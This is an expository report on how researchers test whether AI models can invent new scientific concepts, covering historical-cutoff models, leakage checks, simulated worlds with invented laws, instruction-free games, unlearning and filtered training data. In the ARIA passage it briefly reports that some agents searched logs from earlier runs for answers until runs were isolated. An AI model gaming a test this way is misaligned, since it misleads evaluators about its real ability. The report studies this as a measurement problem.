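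In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked language models about economic growth at particular dates, including models whose training text ended too early to contain the answers. They measured the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. The models that could not have seen the answers still scored up to 0.64, because they had general expectations about different periods. To detect leakage, researchers therefore need to compare a model with others that cannot have seen the answer.

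A cutoff date can fail to exclude later texts when books are misdated. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model on Chinese texts written before 1840. Most of the books had no dates, so a rule assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the 6th-century Liang dynasty. The collection ended up with 20th-century text but almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it correctly predicted the first character of the next.

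Liu then dated the books again and trained a new model. The new collection still included at least four books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. Liu found these by searching for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. Tests on the finished model revealed none of them. A committee running an Einstein test would therefore have to inspect the training text, since a model may show no knowledge of later events even if that text describes them.

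### What a failure would show

The models tested so far are too weak for their failures to tell us much. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most of the questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
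| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so it was unlikely to find quantum theory. Modern language may be part of the difficulty. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in an older style, the scores of Hla's model and TypewriterLM rose by about four percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's fell by 12. Qwen3-4B still scored well above both.

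Poor scans also handicap these models, because software that converts old printed pages to text makes many mistakes. The Decoder reports that simple automatic cleaning closed only part of the gap between such text and clean text. Newer software based on language models makes fewer mistakes, but talkie's developers avoided it because it can invent modern facts while transcribing.

The models also seem to have trouble putting what they know into answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. When models only had to rank several given answers by probability, talkie was correct on 44% of the knowledge and inference questions, compared with 34% for a model of the same design trained on the web. But when models had to write their own answers, as an Einstein test would require, those trained only on old text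 did much worse than commercial models. Tuning talkie for conversation also lowered its score on the knowledge and inference questions from 44% to 25%.

A less obvious problem is language. The best-documented historical-cutoff models learned from English text, but Einstein's sources were mostly in German, so a model trained on this text would have to reach general relativity without most of what he had read. Max Planck's work on heat radiation, Philipp Lenard's measurements of the photoelectric effect and Hermann Minkowski's geometry of spacetime all appeared in German first. The mathematics of curved spaces that Marcel Grossmann showed Einstein came from a paper in French by two Italians. Science is also a small part of the training text. The Royal Society's papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's, although the Harvard library books that supply most of the rest include some science.

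Larger models would help, but only a limited amount of old text exists. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that proved theorems in 2026. Reinforcement learning might narrow the gap, because a model can practise mathematics with a proof checker without reading any later physics.

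To help interpret a failure by talkie, researchers could give it and its modern twin the same description of the problems physicists faced in 1905. If even the twin, which was surely trained on text about relativity, could not explain the theory coherently, talkie's failure would be better evidence of the models' small size than of the limits of old text. Talkie's failure would be interesting if the twin could solve comparable problems that were new to both models.

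### What a success would show

A correct answer would be much stronger evidence than a failure, provided leakage and hints in the prompt could be ruled out. Its strength would also depend on which ideas were already in circulation at the cutoff. Hassabis's choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle in 1907, and Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. A model that had read all the physics up to 1911 would therefore already have the equivalence principle, which Zahavy thinks a language model could not have supplied. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, but Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do most of that mathematics.

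The bending of starlight would help to separate what Einstein knew in 1911 from what he found later. In 1911 he used the equivalence principle to calculate that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by an angle of

2*GM*/(*c*²*R*),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* is the speed of light, and *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to about 0.87 seconds of arc. Newton's mechanics gives the same angle for a particle moving at the speed of light, so a model could get this far without any new concept. General relativity doubles the angle to about 1.75, because space near the Sun is curved as well. A single number could easily leak, but a derivation that explained the factor of two would be hard to assemble from stray footnotes.

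To test for the equivalence principle too, the cutoff would have to be before 1907, and to test for special relativity it would have to be before 1905. Even that leaves a problem. By 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published almost the same equations as Einstein's, including this one for the time *t*′ of a moving observer:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *x* and *t* are the place and time of an event for someone at rest, and *v* is the observer's speed. Lorentz called *t*′ local time and considered it a mathematical aid. He believed the true time was that of the ether. Einstein dropped the ether and treated both times as equally real.

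A model that tidied up Lorentz's theory would make the same predictions as Einstein, and its equations would arguably pass a test of formal equivalence, but it would have kept the old framework. According to 张, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems' theories by their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as by their accuracy. Simplicity would favour Einstein's theory because it needs no undetectable ether.

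The examiners could also ask the model which of two clocks in relative motion shows the true time. In Lorentz's framework this question has an answer, even if no experiment could reveal it. A model that had made Einstein's change of framework would reply that neither clock's time is truer than the other's, and that the question wrongly assumes there is a single true time.

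## How else could concept invention be measured?

Researchers can test far stronger models than the historical-cutoff ones if they hide the answer another way. They can invent laws that hold only in a simulated world, disguise a known discovery, or remove one concept from an otherwise modern model. They can also ignore where a concept came from and measure how useful it is.

### Worlds with invented laws

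In a hidden-rule environment, a system has to discover made-up laws by experiment. The British research agency ARIA built five of them, themed on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with about five rules that don't hold on Earth. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how an agent called Albert explored them. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment on simulated instruments. A language model performs each of these steps, and the cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

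With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run has a 70% chance of a perfect score in that world. Some agents looked for the answers in logs from earlier runs when these were visible, so ARIA had to isolate the runs. ARIA also keeps the rules secret so that future models can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are.

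*NewtonBench* (2025), a physics benchmark, tests whether models can recover altered versions of known laws. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object in *DiscoverPhysics* that such tests supply the relevant variables. Their benchmark has 22 worlds, including some with invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. An agent places test particles and watches them move. To pass, it must submit both a program that predicts their motion well and a good explanation in words.

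Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of these worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 22% on a single attempt and 36% at least once in five. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a type of law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. This is a good reason to score explanations separately from predictions, though another Claude model judged the explanations. Both models did worst in worlds with hidden structure.

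These agents knew that the laws might be unfamiliar, but the 12 models in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) were given no task and no warning. They could push and throw objects in a simulated room and build simple devices. One law was altered in 14 of the 15 scenes. In one scene, a force pushes a red ball north but pauses for a while after the model pushes or throws anything. GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%), though the difference may be due to chance.

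The scene with ordinary physics was a useful control. The judge rejected 36% of the reports on it, either for claiming that a law had changed or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. A test that doesn't count wrong rules, like ARIA's, can't detect these errors.

### Does finding a rule require a new concept?

Choosing a good experiment doesn't usually require inventing a concept. In another of Yang and colleagues' scenes, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour whenever they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, so they were swapping. The experiment was well chosen, but both hypotheses combined familiar concepts.

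The invisible particles in DiscoverPhysics come closer to requiring a new concept, because the agent has to assume something it can't observe, as BACON did with hidden properties. But today's models have read about dark matter. More generally, anyone who can program a hidden law in such a world has already expressed it in existing concepts. A new abstraction may still be useful if its definition is long and the agent needs it repeatedly, but designers would have to check this by comparing the shortest descriptions with and without the new term.

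*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) describes formulating the question as the hard problem of science. Yang and colleagues' scenes also test part of this ability, because a model has to notice that something needs explaining. They don't test whether it can recognise that a question rests on a bad assumption.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games on a coloured grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), at least two out of ten human testers finished each game on their first try. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5%.

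The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a strong human player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every game, with twice as many actions as the human player, would score 0.25/15, or 1.7%. So the models tested in March can't have done much more than finish some of the easy opening levels.

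Models have since done far better when given suitable tools and instructions. *Witness* (2026) cites a result of about 99%, though only on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

Such results are hard to interpret because the people who build the set-ups may supply the model with strategies. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that one set-up raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The format may also matter. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of these, although it had scored only 0.4% on the official test. The text versions don't copy the originals exactly, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty lay in handling the grids.

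By design, ARC-AGI-3 uses only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, simple shapes and bouncing, so most of what a player has to discover is new combinations of familiar ideas. Because later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, a player might form a new abstraction in one level and reuse it in another, but the score can't show whether this happened. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier type of ARC puzzle. Researchers examined the internal representations of models working on puzzles built around 16 concepts and found that they reflected the operations a puzzle required more than the concept behind it.

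### Disguised discoveries

Researchers can also disguise a real discovery instead of inventing a law. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, then asking models to reconstruct the solutions. But a good description of a problem often identifies the discovery. A modern model asked what a physicist could learn by dropping things in a closed box will probably recognise Einstein's thought experiment, even if the question never mentions gravity.

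The full study reduced this risk by using recent research. Mishra and colleagues (2025) took 1,214 papers from a machine-learning conference and had a language model restate each abstract as a problem without its solution. Other models proposed solutions and revised them after criticism. The best system solved more than 70% of the problems, according to a language-model judge, but matched the published approach at most 19% of the time.

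Mishra and colleagues take the gap as evidence of genuine problem-solving. It does show that the models weren't just reciting the papers, but they may have recalled another known method. For one problem, how to make AI agents run faster, the published solution borrowed an idea from computer processors, which start work on likely next steps before it is clear whether those steps will be needed. The models suggested more conventional measures, such as storing earlier results. Models that did match a published solution may also have recalled it, because some of the papers could have been public before the models' training ended.

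*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises a broader objection to rediscovery tests. The designers know what they are looking for, so they may build part of the answer into the system without realising it. SciNet's planets, which moved around the Sun at a constant speed, are an example.

### Making a model forget

A third approach is to remove the concept from a trained model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Robert Yang, 2025) proposes making the model forget a result, along with its paraphrases and the intermediate steps that lead to it. The model would then try to derive the result again using basic axioms and tools. Deciding where the forgetting should stop is hard because the axioms also imply the result, so a model that had forgotten everything that implies it would have nothing to work with.

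In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether three small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters could reinvent 20 famous algorithms. They first rewarded each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about a particular algorithm, then gave it a programming problem with a time limit based on that algorithm's speed. Without hints, none of the models recovered nine of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's method of multiplying matrices. Step-by-step hints raised one model's average success rate from 30% to 73%, so it could still write the programs once the idea was explained.

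Both the successes and the failures are hard to interpret. The models often recovered Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route, but all three had also forgotten it least. Some failures may be due to general damage to the model. After Google's Gemma model forgot how to reverse a method of rearranging text, its score on a mathematics contest fell from 82% to 46%. But another model also failed to recover the reversal procedure, and its contest score hardly changed.

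Zhao and colleagues also prevented models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing their weights. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The models had evidently been using the names to recall what they knew, so a model given no hints in an ordinary test may not be reasoning from first principles.

### Leaving a concept out of training

A cleaner but more expensive method is to filter the concept out of the training text and train a new model. Linguists already do this with grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which researchers remove every sentence of a certain type, train one model on the remainder and another on the full text, and compare the two. For example, they might remove sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and test whether the model trained on the remainder still makes the verb agree with "keys".

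*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, models trained on text with phrases like "a beautiful five days" filtered out still learned to accept them, apparently from related phrases. But when other researchers inserted made-up words into the training text, the models learned how to use the words only from direct examples. The successes with filtered text may therefore depend partly on patterns the filters missed. In an example from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a filter for phrases like "those books" missed "those products" because "products" was not on its list of nouns.

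*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) warns that filtering can also make a model lose a rare rule even if every example of the rule stays in the text, presumably because other patterns become more common.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) applies the method to zero. Researchers trained models on arithmetic problems that did not contain zero and tested them on problems that did. Some of the models had first learned English from text without numbers or arithmetic symbols. A comparison model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text predicted arithmetic problems much better, which suggests that the filter had worked. This kind of test can show whether a model can extend arithmetic to zero, but not whether it would invent zero unprompted, because the test supplies the problems that require it.

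A concept filtered out of training data can also survive in another part of the system. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered concepts such as the zebra out of the pictures and captions used to train a model that handles both images and text. The language model inside it still recognised the concepts.

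### Measuring the concept itself

All these tests are designed to ensure that the answer was absent from the training data. They don't show whether a correct answer contains a reusable concept, so researchers also need to examine what the system produced.

One measure is how much the concept shortens descriptions, as in DreamCoder's library. The ARC Prize Foundation used a similar measure to check whether its games were new. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Shortness misses part of a concept's value, though. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that a new basic concept also makes it possible to think of patterns that were previously inaccessible.

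Transfer to new cases is a better measure of concept invention. In *SCALE* (2026), a language model proposed concepts after reviewing earlier experiences, and the system kept only those that also worked on new cases. One was a hazard that combined three features: a rigid fragment, a sharp edge and likely contact. The concepts didn't automatically make routine classification more accurate. The designers supplied the features, so the system could form new abstractions from them but could not discover a property they had not listed.

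Researchers can also test whether a concept can be taught to others, as they did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. If human students failed to learn it, that would be weak evidence against the concept, because it might just be hard for people. Teaching it to another copy of the model may be a fairer test. Topographic similarity, by contrast, would penalise a system for dividing the world differently from the experimenter.

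Ratings of novelty are weak evidence of concept invention. In Mishra and colleagues' study, 20 researchers judged the models' solutions more original than the published ones in 65% of the comparisons where they had a preference. But their agreement about originality was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Deep Research* (2025) notes that even experts struggle to assess novelty. They can compare an idea only with what they have read, and may not know how common it is among models. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* reports that models asked for new concepts often reused properties that other models had invented.

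*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) points out that language models are also questionable judges. When Mishra and colleagues replaced an OpenAI judge with a Qwen judge, the success rate rose from 74% to 84% for the OpenAI model's solutions and from 44% to 67% for the Qwen model's. If judges' verdicts differ this much on whether a solution works, their ratings of its originality deserve little weight.

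### A test without negative numbers

Training a model without negative numbers, as proposed, would be a good test if the experimenters combined filtering with measures of reuse. They would start with modern text and remove every passage that treats an amount as less than nothing, including mentions of overdrafts and temperatures below zero. They would keep ordinary subtraction and statements such as "Ann owes Ben three coins", which describe a debt without treating it as a number.

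It is sensible to check the filter by reading a random sample, as *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) did, but the experimenters would also need to search for specific kinds of leftover negative numbers, such as dates before the year zero on a timeline or computer code that counts backwards past zero. If people read 3,000 documents and find no negative numbers, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one document in a thousand contains any. In a collection of 100 million documents, that could still leave up to 100,000 that do.

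A control model would learn from the same amount of text from the same sources, with negative numbers included. The two models should do equally well on problems that don't involve negative numbers. If the control model can't solve the main problems either, the filtered model's failure is little evidence that it can't invent the concept.

Both models could work on three kinds of records: coins that traders hold or owe, steps east or west of a tree, and minutes that a train is early or late. For example, a train that is three minutes late, loses four more and then makes up nine is two minutes early. Nobody would tell the models that the three kinds have anything in common. Each model could write in a short notebook, its only memory between problems.

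Adding two changes involves four cases: both go one way, both go the other way, or they go opposite ways with either the first or the second larger. A model that treats each of the three kinds of record separately needs 12 rules. A model that uses one general kind of quantity needs the four rules only once, plus three translations, or seven in total. The limit on the notebook would favor the general version.

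The experimenters would then give the notebook to a fresh copy of the filtered model and ask it to solve unfamiliar problems, such as the simultaneous equations that Chinese mathematicians solved with red and black rods. If the copy solved 20% of them with a blank notebook and 60% with the first model's notebook, the notes would have added 40 percentage points. For another comparison, the experimenters would test the copy with notes containing the 12 separate rules.

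The filtered model's results could count at different grades:

- Recombination: the model solves new problems by combining addition and subtraction with "owed", "west" or "late", but keeps separate rules for each.
- New abstraction: it defines one kind of quantity for all three, and a fresh copy can use the definition to solve the equations. Any symbol would do, since the model couldn't know that people write a minus sign.
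- Framework change: it stops treating numbers as answers to "how many?". It no longer considers 3 − 5 a mistake or asks what each number counts, and it raises new questions without prompting, such as which number multiplied by itself gives minus one.

After a success, the experimenters should look for leaks again. They could use influence functions, which estimate how much each training passage affected an answer. Sindlinger and colleagues found that these usually identify relevant passages, but not always ones that contain the feature in question, so people would still have to read the passages. The experimenters would also deserve some credit for choosing three kinds of records with the same hidden structure.

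### Comparing the tests

The table compares these tests with historical-cutoff models. The last column gives the highest grade of novelty that a success could support, assuming the experimenters had ruled out leaks.

| Test | How it keeps the answer from the model | How the answer can still get in | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical-cutoff model | Training text ends before the discovery | Misdated text, modern tuning, hints | Framework change |
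| Invented laws | The laws hold only in a simulation | Old logs, resemblance to known laws | Usually recombination |
| Games without instructions | The player gets no rules or goals | Practice on similar games, strategies in the set-up | New abstraction, if later levels reuse it |
| Disguised discovery | The problem omits the usual terms | Recall, hints in the wording | Depends on the discovery, but recall is hard to rule out |
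| Forgetting | Further training suppresses the concept | Knowledge that remains in the weights | New abstraction |
| Filtered training text | The text omits the concept | Passages that the filter missed | Framework change, if the concept requires one |
| Reuse, transfer and teaching | It doesn't | The concept may already be in the training data | New abstraction, if another test shows that it was absent |
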